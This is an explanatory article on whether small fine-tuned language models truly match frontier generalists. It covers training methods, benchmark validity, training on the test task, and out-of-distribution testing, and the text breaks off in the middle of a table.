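# Comparing narrowly fine-tuned small models with frontier generalists: what the benchmark scores show

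## What does it mean to say that a small tuned model matches a frontier system?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which token is likely to come next, and a model's size is usually given as its number of parameters. The best-known models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose, so the same model can draft letters, write software and solve equations. A frontier generalist is one of the strongest of these at the time of a comparison, used without any training on the task in question. A tuned model has been trained further on a single task or a narrow family of tasks. Most tuned models are small.

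Reports that a tuned model equals or beats a frontier generalist are now common. In a typical example, *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) describes a half-billion-parameter model tuned for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things in a text are related, such as a person and the town where they were born. The model averaged 0.83 over seven test sets, against 0.69 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper adds that this does not make small models intrinsically stronger. The meaning of the result depends on how the training works and on which claim a reader wants to support with it.

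### Two ways to tune a model

As a toy example, a small model that is bad at multiplying two-digit numbers might occasionally give the correct answer to 17 × 24, which is 408, but get it wrong most of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works from examples. Someone prepares a few thousand questions, each with the output the model ought to give: "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408". The training program feeds in the question and reads off the probability that the model assigns to each successive token of that output. If the model puts a probability of only 0.3 on "340" after "17 × 20 =", the program nudges the parameters so that the figure rises. In symbols, for a question $x$ and a target output $y$, it lowers

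$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current parameters $\theta$. After enough examples the model multiplies the way the examples do, layout included. People need not write the examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a 3-billion-parameter model for mathematics and programming from the Chinese company Sina Weibo; they had strong existing models write the worked solutions.

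Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs only a way to check the result, not a worked solution. For example, a model answers 17 × 24 eight times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final number is 408 and 0 otherwise. If two attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. A simple version of the scheme subtracts this average from each reward, so each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these figures. This strengthens whatever habits happened to lead to 408, without showing the model how to multiply.

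If all eight attempts at a question fail, or all eight succeed, every attempt scores the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Xu and colleagues therefore drop problems that their model always or never solves, and give most weight to those it solves about half the time. Their recipe, like many, starts with SFT, which gets the model to produce some correct answers, and then uses RLVR to make it produce them reliably. Researchers disagree about how much RLVR adds beyond reliability. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the base model (the model before tuning) narrows or closes the gap when it gets as many attempts as the tuned model, and others in which the gains are hard to recover that way.

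### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A model only does the task, and readers infer the phenomenon from its score.

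The headline score is usually pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt. Since answers vary between attempts, careful testers run many and average the results. A model that solves a problem in 48 of 64 attempts scores 0.75 on it. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Before picking a token, the software divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ and turns them into probabilities, $p_i \propto e^{z_i/T}$. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5. Close to zero, the model almost always picks the more likely token. Xu and colleagues test at a temperature of 1.0 and average over 64 runs on most of their mathematics benchmarks.

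A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that prompts the model, collects its answers and marks them. For agents, which are models that carry out many steps with tools, the harness also supplies the tools and the control loop. One of the models that Christou and Tsoumakas tuned scored exactly zero on relation extraction because it printed its reasoning where the harness expected a label. With the reasoning switched off, the same model scored 0.18, which is still poor but does measure how well it extracts relations.

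### One bar chart, three claims

Suppose a bar chart shows a tuned model at 91 and a frontier generalist at 84. Some readers will conclude that they should buy the tuned model, others that the training recipe works, and others that small models have caught up with frontier systems. Each conclusion needs different evidence.

A deployment claim is a claim that a particular system does a particular job better or more cheaply. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) supports one well. The tutoring company Preply, where all three work, wanted software to mark which points of grammar a learner attempts in a lesson and whether each use is correct. On 689 utterances that mirror the company's normal traffic, with human annotators supplying the right answers, the tuned model of 0.8 billion parameters found 85% of the annotations it should have found. GPT-5.4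 found 63% and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol found 76%, and a larger share of the tuned model's annotations were correct. It costs about a sixteenth as much to run as GPT-5.4. This kind of claim should be judged on a sample of the real work, with the rival set up as the company would really use it, and on what each system costs. The comparison is fair for this purpose even though only the tuned model was trained on the task, because that training is what Preply paid for.

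A method claim is that a particular training recipe caused the gain. Testing it requires comparing the same model with and without the recipe, everything else equal, and a frontier model's score is close to irrelevant. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) follows this design. It compares a base model with versions trained separately on each of five datasets, using the same tasks, harness and settings, and gives a 95% confidence interval for every gain. A comparison with the base model can still overstate a recipe's effect. Preply's untuned 0.8-billion-parameter model found 0.2% of the annotations, largely because it could not produce the required format; the harness could not read its output on 75% to 92% of examples. Most of the difference between that score and the tuned model's 85% might be formatting. Celikik and colleagues provide a more informative control,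 a copy of the same model trained on GPT-5.4's raw annotations without their cleaning, rebalancing and synthetic examples. It reached 45%. The 40-point difference is good evidence for their data pipeline as a whole, though not for any one part of it.

Claims about a training method also tend to become claims about model size. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the score of a 0.8-billion-parameter model from 0.092 to 0.352, and that of a previous-generation 3-billion-parameter model from 0.199 to 0.341. The paper does not conclude that RLVR does more for small models, because the two experiments also differed in model generation, corpus, reward and recipe.

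A capability claim is that the tuned model is as able as the frontier generalist, either in general or in some broad domain such as mathematics. If that is true, the two should score about equally on any fair test of the ability, including tests that nobody trained for, so the claim needs evidence from a range of tests. VibeThinker-3B is a useful case because its developers, Xu and colleagues, report such a range. On AIME26, the 2026 edition of an American mathematics competition, it scores 94.3 in single attempts, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 91.7. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scores 70.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scores 91.9. Xu and colleagues say that their result does not make a 3-billion-parameter model equal to leading general-purpose systems overall. They argue that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into few parameters but broad knowledge does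 not. They may be right, but the model does not consistently match Gemini 3 Pro even in mathematics. Of the five mathematics benchmarks in the same table, AIME26 is the only one on which it leads Gemini 3 Pro without extra computation at test time.

Whether a small tuned model matches a frontier system can also depend on the kind of input. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) compares small tuned models with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, giving every model the same prompt, checker and limit on answer length. GPT-5.5 leads on both sets of text tasks, while the tuned model leads on all three sets of visual tasks.

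To compare the claims, suppose a firm tunes a small model to sort its invoices into accounting categories, then tests it more widely than the job requires.

| Test (per cent correct) | Base model | Same model after tuning | Frontier generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own invoices | 58 | 91 | 84 |
| Invoices from another country | 55 | 70 | 83 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 41 | 39 | 96 |
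| Questions about long contracts | 30 | 28 | 88 |
| Repairing faulty code | 12 | 11 | 79 |
| Cost per 1,000 items | $0.10 | $0.10 | $4.00 |

The deployment claim is true, because the tuned model sorts the firm's invoices better than the frontier system at a fortieth of the price. The method claim also has support, since tuning added 33 points on those invoices, provided that the firm ran both versions under the same conditions. The capability claim is false, because the tuned model trails by 13 points on foreign invoices and by at least 57 on everything other than invoices. A chart of only the top row would hide these gaps, since it would look the same for a tuned model that scored 91 in every row.

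### Four kinds of validity

Social scientists have long had terms for the ways a study that looks sound can fail to support its conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts four kinds of validity from a 2002 framework by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. It applies them to experiments on people who use AI, but they fit comparisons between models with little change.

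| Validity | The question | What threatens it in these comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the score measure the ability that the claim names? | Practice on the test's task; contamination (test items, or close copies, in the training data) |
| Internal | Did the supposed cause produce the difference? | A weakly prompted rival; unequal sampling settings or harnesses; scores copied from other reports |
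| Statistical | Is the difference bigger than chance variation? | Too few runs or too few test items |
| External | Does the result hold for other data, tasks and settings? | Test items that closely resemble the training data |

Papers draw the borders between these categories differently. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) treats internal validity as a precondition of construct validity, while *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) treats construct validity as a matter of external validity. Contamination could fit in more than one row. The classification matters little as long as someone asks each question.

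Construct validity is the hardest of the four to check because no one can measure an ability directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the standard approach. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity), and the agreement should be weaker with benchmarks of something else (discriminant validity). If a tuned model does well on one mathematics test but worse on similar ones, the test may no longer measure what it used to, at least for that model. The way questions are written can also weaken a test's validity, even without any training. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME is a calculator-free exam, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it therefore does not predict how a model handles large numbers.

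Benchmark builders often don't check what their tests measure or whether differences in scores could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its findings may not apply to them.

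Whether a confound matters depends on the claim. Training on the test's task undermines a capability claim because the score then reflects that training as well as the model's ability. It doesn't undermine a method claim, where the training is the treatment being studied, or a deployment claim, where the tuned model is the product. A poorly prompted rival doesn't affect a method claim that makes no comparison with one, but it can invalidate a deployment claim, because the buyer could have used a better prompt at almost no cost. Having too few runs weakens all three kinds of claim.

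### How small, and which frontier?

"Small" has no fixed meaning. Rosenblat (2026), in *When Smaller Models Win*, republished by O'Reilly, cites researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA who draw the line at 10 billion parameters. His own examples of small models that win start at 258 million parameters, with a family of models that convert PDF files to text. *How to Train Your Little Dragon* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that beats GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 at writing optimisation scripts for graphics processors. The models it is compared with range up to trillions of parameters. The model that the investment firm Bridgewater tuned to filter financial documents has 235 billion parameters, according to ZenML's *Fine-Tuning Financial Document Filtering with Expert Judgment* (2026), which makes it nearly a thousand times the size of Rosenblat's smallest example. It belongs in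 this literature because it is tuned, despite its size. Size ratios are often impossible to state. Xu and colleagues, for example, can give no parameter count for any of the eight proprietary models in their main comparison.

The term "frontier" is also used loosely. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) names GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leading models of May 2026. The main comparison in the VibeThinker-3B report, dated the following month, includes no models newer than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Christou and Tsoumakas chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic also sold the stronger Opus line. *Frontier Lag* calls this second pattern "tier lag", which means testing a model when a more capable one in the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available.

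They also tried to measure how outdated the models in published tests are. Across 12,668 papers that evaluate language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, the median paper's best model trailed the strongest model available at the time of testing by 10.45 points on an index of general capability. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate relies on assumed test dates, and among the 746 papers that state a date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Probably few of these papers compare tuned models with generalists, so the figure is at best a hint about how current the generalists in such comparisons are.

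The size of a tuned model's lead can depend heavily on which frontier model it is compared with. Preply's tuned model leads GPT-5.4 by 22 points in the share of annotations found, and GPT-5.6 Sol by 9. Preply had been running GPT-5.4, so the 22-point lead is the improvement it got. The 9-point lead is a better starting point for judging whether a model of 0.8 billion parameters has reached the frontier, even at this one job. The lead over the newest models may be smaller still, since *How to Train Your Little Dragon* was already testing GPT-6 Astra in the same month.

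## How much of the win comes from having practised the test's task?

Preply's tuned model had trained on examples of the annotation task used in the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol was given the task for the first time in a prompt. The tuned model's 9-point lead therefore reflects differences in both grammatical skill and familiarity with the markers' standards. Almost every comparison between a tuned model and a frontier generalist gives the tuned model this kind of practice. Judging ability from such a lead requires at least a rough estimate of how much the practice added to the score.

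### Practice and leakage

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, named this kind of practice "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test's tasks while training a model. A developer might mix questions and answers into the web text that a model learns from, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that does best on benchmarks. None of this requires seeing a test item, so it is not contamination. It is like a student working through old exam papers, whereas contamination is more like getting hold of this year's paper. Developers try to filter out contamination, but they usually train on the test task deliberately. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't object to the practice itself, but different models have had different amounts of it, which confounds comparisons between them.

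The line between leakage and practice is blurred. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words. In the training data of the open model Olmo 3, they found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard contamination filter they tried removed only 6.5% of the duplicates. They then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the puzzles in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not practised. It stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, but that control is weak because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there. Training on the duplicates therefore had the effect of practice, making the model better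 at MuSR puzzles in general and perhaps at little else.

Outsiders can rarely check what a model has practised. *Position: Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* covers 30 models and finds information on how far the training data overlap with the tests for only 9. Researchers have therefore had to infer the effect of practice from the scores.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

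Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. Their two main benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and MMLU, which tests knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions.

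Newer models have often had more computing power behind them, so a fair comparison has to allow for it. The usual estimate of pretraining compute (the arithmetic spent on a model's first and longest round of training, on general text) is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times as large but trained on only 2 trillion tokens, so its total is similar, about 8.4 × 10²³. To compare old and new models at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation:

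$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

- $A$ is the model's accuracy on the benchmark and $C$ is its pretraining compute.
- $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K.
- $c_e$ is the level of $\log C$ at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the $\max$ sets the first term to zero.
- $\alpha$ is the slope: how much accuracy rises with each further unit of $\log C$.
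- $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others.
- $\theta$ is the number of interest, the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.
- $\epsilon$ is random noise.

The newer models scored about 7 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. Every model then got the same further training, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Afterwards the gap was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained far more from the training, and some rose more than ten points from chance level. The gap doesn't seem to have closed because the training settings might have suited the older models better, since it stayed at half a point on MMLU when Dominguez-Olmedo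 and colleagues gave only the newer models the best of five learning rates.

The pattern fits the idea that newer models had practised more, but nobody had observed the practice, so the team produced it deliberately. They took only older models, left one copy of each alone and trained another copy on the task data. The trained copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, close to the leads of the newer models. When both copies then received the task training, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. A modest amount of task training can therefore give a model a lead of ten or twenty points over an otherwise identical one. Many wins over frontier systems are about this size. For example, Christou and Tsoumakas's relation-extraction model led GPT-5.4 by 14 points.

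Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested the same models on the same questions in different formats. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is the option it rates as the likeliest continuation of the question, without seeing the options listed together. In this format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the questions in the style of MMLU, with the options listed and lettered, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Converting MMLU to cloze format cut their lead on that test to 0.8 points. A model that had memorised the questions should have benefited in both formats, so contamination is a poor explanation. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not obviously know more.

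The adjustment works less well on some harder benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead at equal compute (points) | After equal task training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH, level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
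| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |

In the last column, only the leads on MMLU Pro and the hardest MATH problems are statistically significant. They may reflect real differences in ability, or the practice may not have matched the tests. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while the training questions mostly had four. Removing six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question shrank the remaining lead to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant.

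There is a reasonable objection to the GSM8K result. Hundreds of thousands of solved problems teach mathematics as well as the conventions of a test, so the training might have wiped out real differences in skill along with differences in practice. It did not wipe out everything, though. After the training, accuracy still rose with compute, and followed the fitted line more closely than before. The multiple-choice experiments avoid the objection better, because there the questions stayed the same and only the format changed. They are the cleaner evidence, and they put the value of knowing the format at 11 or 12 points for these models. (The same adjustment also shrinks the apparent progress of models over time, which matters for forecasts.)

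### What happens to rankings when every model practises

As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners used to high altitude had an advantage and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this into a general method, train-before-test, in which each model first trains on the benchmark's own training set. They compared it with direct evaluation, which tests each model as released, on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The method required 1,464 separately tuned models, one for each combination of model and benchmark.

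If benchmarks measure something general, they ought to rank models in roughly the same order. Zhang and colleagues measure the agreement with Kendall's tau. Take two benchmarks and every possible pair of models, and check whether the same model is ahead on both:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Under direct evaluation, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better in 24% of cases. After equal training, the average rose to 0.76 and disagreements fell to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84 even between the two mathematics benchmarks, which might be expected to agree already.

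The scores also became simpler in structure. Arrange them in a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. Once each row's average has been subtracted, the table has rank one if every remaining entry is a number belonging to the benchmark times a number belonging to the model:

$$s_{ij} = m_i + a_i b_j$$

Here $m_i$ is the average score on benchmark $i$, $a_i$ is how strongly that benchmark separates models, and $b_j$ is the general strength of model $j$. Suppose three models have strengths of −1, 0 and 1. A benchmark with an average of 60 and a separation of 10 gives them 50, 60 and 70, and one with an average of 50 and a separation of 20 gives them 30, 50 and 70. In this example, a single number per model accounts for every score. In the real data, the best single number per model explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after equal training. Among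 Alibaba's Qwen models alone, it explained 93%. Zhang and colleagues call the result "essentially rank one", which is a fair description of the Qwen models but slightly overstates the result for the full set.

Zhang and colleagues find that one number largely determines how well a model does after practice, and that this number rises with pretraining compute. If they are right, a small tuned model that beats a much stronger one on a task only the small model has practised should usually lose once both have practised it.

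It is less certain how widely that inference applies. None of the 61 models has more than 14 billion parameters, for reasons of cost, and most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. The team also dropped six benchmarks that behaved oddly under tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and this may have made the remaining ones look more consistent. The smallest models have only 70 million parameters, and such a wide range makes rankings more likely to agree, since nearly any test will put the weakest models at the bottom.

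*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiles published scores of 84 frontier models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model explain more than 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that the models share, even though the models weren't first given equal training on the tests. This is possibly because frontier developers already prepare for much the same tests, and to a fairly even degree, but the data can't show this. The scores come from many sources with different test settings, and fewer than a quarter of the possible scores are available. Still, the available scores make it less likely that the simple structure disappears above 14 billion parameters.

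### Equal practice without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training set, including AIME, the mathematics competition on which VibeThinker-3B beat Gemini 3 Pro. A tester can use practice examples from other datasets, but the choice of dataset can affect the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets in turn. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

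Their alternative, test-time RL alignment, uses the test questions themselves but almost none of the answers. ("Alignment" here means fitting a model to a task, not to human values.) It has two stages:

1. The model practises by RLVR on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the form that an answer should take.
2. The model practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers. It attempts each one 32 times, and the program treats the commonest final answer as correct. If 14 attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408, ten in 398 and the rest in other numbers, the attempts that reached 408 earn the reward.

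The second stage works only if the commonest answer is usually right. Otherwise the model becomes more confident in its mistakes.

Wang and Heckel applied this two-stage alignment to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had made from it by SFT or reinforcement learning. In published scores, the tuned versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After alignment, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model overtook several of the tuned ones. The gap narrowed by even more points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Before alignment, the base version scored 0.6% on MATH500 and its tuned counterpart scored 50.0%. Afterward, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%.

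The last figure is odd because the tuned model did worse after more training. The likely reason is that the 50.0% comes from the original paper, which used its own test settings, while Wang and Heckel measured the 46.3% themselves. The change of settings may therefore explain part of the drop in the tuned model's lead, but it can't explain much of it here. Even if the tuned model keeps its original 50.0%, its lead falls from 49 points to about 9.

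One kind of tuned model stayed ahead of the base model after alignment. These were the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distinction matters because "tuned" describes both models that keep their advantage and models that lose it. VibeThinker-3B also learned from solutions by stronger models before its reinforcement learning, so some of its gain over its own base model would probably survive equal practice. Whether its narrow lead over Gemini 3 Pro on AIME26 would survive depends on how much the same practice would help Gemini.

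### Did the practice reveal an ability or create one?

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are artefacts of familiarity with the task. A sceptic could reply that their second stage is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so it may have taught the base model to reason better, just as the other teams' training taught theirs. The experiment would then show that a cheap recipe works as well as expensive ones, but the gains would still be real.

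In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a short course of reinforcement learning on mathematics. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share in the required format, correct or not, rose from 9% to 53%. Accuracy changed much less when format was ignored. Du and colleagues could also get most of the effect in the untrained model by adding, as it ran, the patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened, which mostly had to do with layout and the steps of a solution. This raised its accuracy in the required format to 19.2%.

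One test of a related model used 29 GSM8K problems that the base version had got wrong and the trained version had got right. Given 64 attempts at each, the base version solved all 29 at least once. But 2,000 further training steps raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting cannot explain.

Both readings are partly right, and the balance depends on how long the training lasts. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) supports this. In its experiments, the first 15 steps of reinforcement learning mainly taught the model how to format answers. All of this evidence comes from small models, which often get the format wrong. A frontier generalist rarely does when the prompt is clear, so less of a tuned model's lead over it should come from formatting alone. The generalist may still not know a task's unwritten conventions, such as which borderline cases the annotators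 counted as errors.

The amount of practice matters as well. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that their training was enough to saturate every model, so that earlier practice no longer counted. *No Second Run* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It compares base models tuned on the same data and finds that, for most, scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples, at a different rate for each model. A model that starts behind can therefore finish ahead. Suppose model A scores 50 after one example and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase, while model B starts at 40 and gains 10. After ten examples A leads by 55 to 50, after 100 they are level at 60, and after 1,000 B leads by 70 to 65. Because the ranking under equal practice can depend on the amount, a tester ought to report it at several amounts.

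### A clinical test that underrated the untuned models

Lack of practice can also make a model look incapable of a job it can nearly do. Wang and Heckel show this with MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark of real clinical decisions. In the version they used, a model receives a patient's history, examination findings, laboratory results and imaging reports in one prompt and must identify which of four conditions the patient has. The benchmark has no training set, and making one would require doctors to annotate cases.

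Google's Gemma-3-1B got 21.9% right when tested directly, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. After test-time alignment it got 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B-it, which Google had already tuned for medicine and following instructions, went from 69.4% to 86%. Two general-purpose Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reached about the accuracy an earlier study had reported for human doctors. The method used the correct diagnoses of only four cases, one for each condition.

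A hospital that had relied on the direct scores might have ruled out models that needed only slight preparation. MedGemma was already tuned for medicine, yet it gained 17 points from getting used to the test. This suggests that unfamiliarity with a test can lower the scores of tuned models as well as raw base models. Unfamiliarity may also partly explain a frontier generalist's low score in a specialised field, though Wang and Heckel did not test a frontier generalist.

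The method failed on the same benchmark when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained without the first stage. The voting rewarded whatever answer was already the most popular. The model eventually diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and scored exactly 25%.

### Where equal training falls short

A company choosing between finished products has little use for train-before-test, and Zhang and colleagues agree that direct evaluation suits that purpose. Training all the models equally before testing shows what each could do after preparation. This matters to a firm that plans to tune a model on its own data, because it needs the model that will be best after tuning, and direct scores predict that poorly.

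A model aligned on the test questions, even with the answers hidden, might adapt to those particular questions and not to the task. Wang and Heckel checked for this by splitting MATH500 in half at random, training on 250 questions and testing on the other 250. Across about a dozen small models, accuracy was only slightly lower on the unseen half than on the practised half. This is good evidence that the models weren't just fitting individual questions, but they could still have been learning patterns specific to MATH500, which both halves share. Spiesberger and colleagues' MuSR model would have passed the same check, because it gained equally on seen and unseen puzzles, yet it did no better on the related benchmark.

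The method also doesn't suit every model and task. Majority voting works poorly for computer code because correct programs can differ in every line, so Wang and Heckel exclude code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that practice on a single example helps only where a model is already strong in the subject. It did almost nothing on hard logic puzzles outside the models' strengths. Test-time alignment may therefore even out familiarity with the task among models that already know some mathematics, but fail to do so for a model that is new to the field.

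Access is the biggest obstacle to comparisons with frontier systems. Some companies don't make it easy to tune their models, and an outsider can't put a closed model through the same training as an open one. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies, perhaps rightly, but testers still lack the access they need. The largest model in any of the three equal-training studies is Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. None of these studies measures how much of a small tuned model's lead over a frontier generalist would remain if both had been trained on the task. Because such training alone can produce leads of ten or twenty points, a lead of that size on one benchmark is weak evidence of greater ability.

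Testers who can't fine-tune a closed frontier model have partial substitutes. They can put solved examples in its prompt, which is a weaker form of practice than training. They can fine-tune a large open model as a stand-in. Or they can leave both models as they are and test them on different tasks, where the tuned model's practice should help less.

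## Does the advantage survive outside the training distribution?

An out-of-distribution test, whose items differ systematically from the tuning data, can show how much of a tuned model's lead depends on having trained on similar items. The tester has to decide how different the items should be. The usual choice is a held-out split, whose items hardly differ from the tuning data.

### Why held-out questions are not enough

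A researcher makes a held-out split by dividing a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. As with the two halves of MATH500, this detects a model that has only memorised answers, but not one that has learned patterns specific to the dataset, such as its topics, layout and marking rule.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how little the split can matter. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on a benchmark's training set and another copy directly on its test set, which would normally be cheating. They then gave both copies the test and calculated what they call the oracle performance gap:

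$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{test}}$ is the score of the copy trained on the test set and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the score of the copy trained on the training set. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, these scores were 91.87 and 91.72 on the word problems of GSM8K, a gap of 0.16%, and 74.00 and 74.04 on the competition problems of MATH. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap never exceeded 1.1%.

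The training questions were therefore as good a preparation for the test as the test questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can't show whether a model has learned to reason or has only fitted the benchmark. A more charitable explanation is that memorising is difficult on any benchmark under RLVR, because the model's only feedback is whether each attempt was right. SFT, which supplies the answers, produced gaps of 5% to 36%, though the comparison isn't clean because SFT left most of the models worse than before. Under either explanation, a good held-out score is evidence against memorisation but doesn't show much about how far the skill extends.

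Harder tests change more than the individual questions. For the firm that tuned a small model to sort its invoices, they might look like this:

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out split | Only the individual items | Invoices set aside at random before training |
| New year | The items date from after the training data | Next year's invoices |
| New format | The job is the same, but its presentation or marking differs | Photographed invoices, or a new list of categories |
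| New domain | The subject or the job itself | Purchase contracts |

Real tests rarely fit one row of the table exactly. A new exam may also be harder than the old one, and a test from another source usually differs in both content and format.

### A new year: AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

The AIME competition is a natural test of the second kind because it publishes new problems in the same style every year. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested about twenty tuned models on the 2024 and 2025 exams, with ten runs per exam and the same software. They concluded that models trained by reinforcement learning are prone to overfitting, meaning they adapt to features of the older problems that the newer ones lack.

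A lower score in 2025 is not enough to show this, since models without the extra training also did worse that year. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting point for many of the tuned models, fell from 28.7 to 22.3. It is more informative to subtract each starting model's score and compare the gains:

| Tuned model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 | Change | Standard error of change |
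|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
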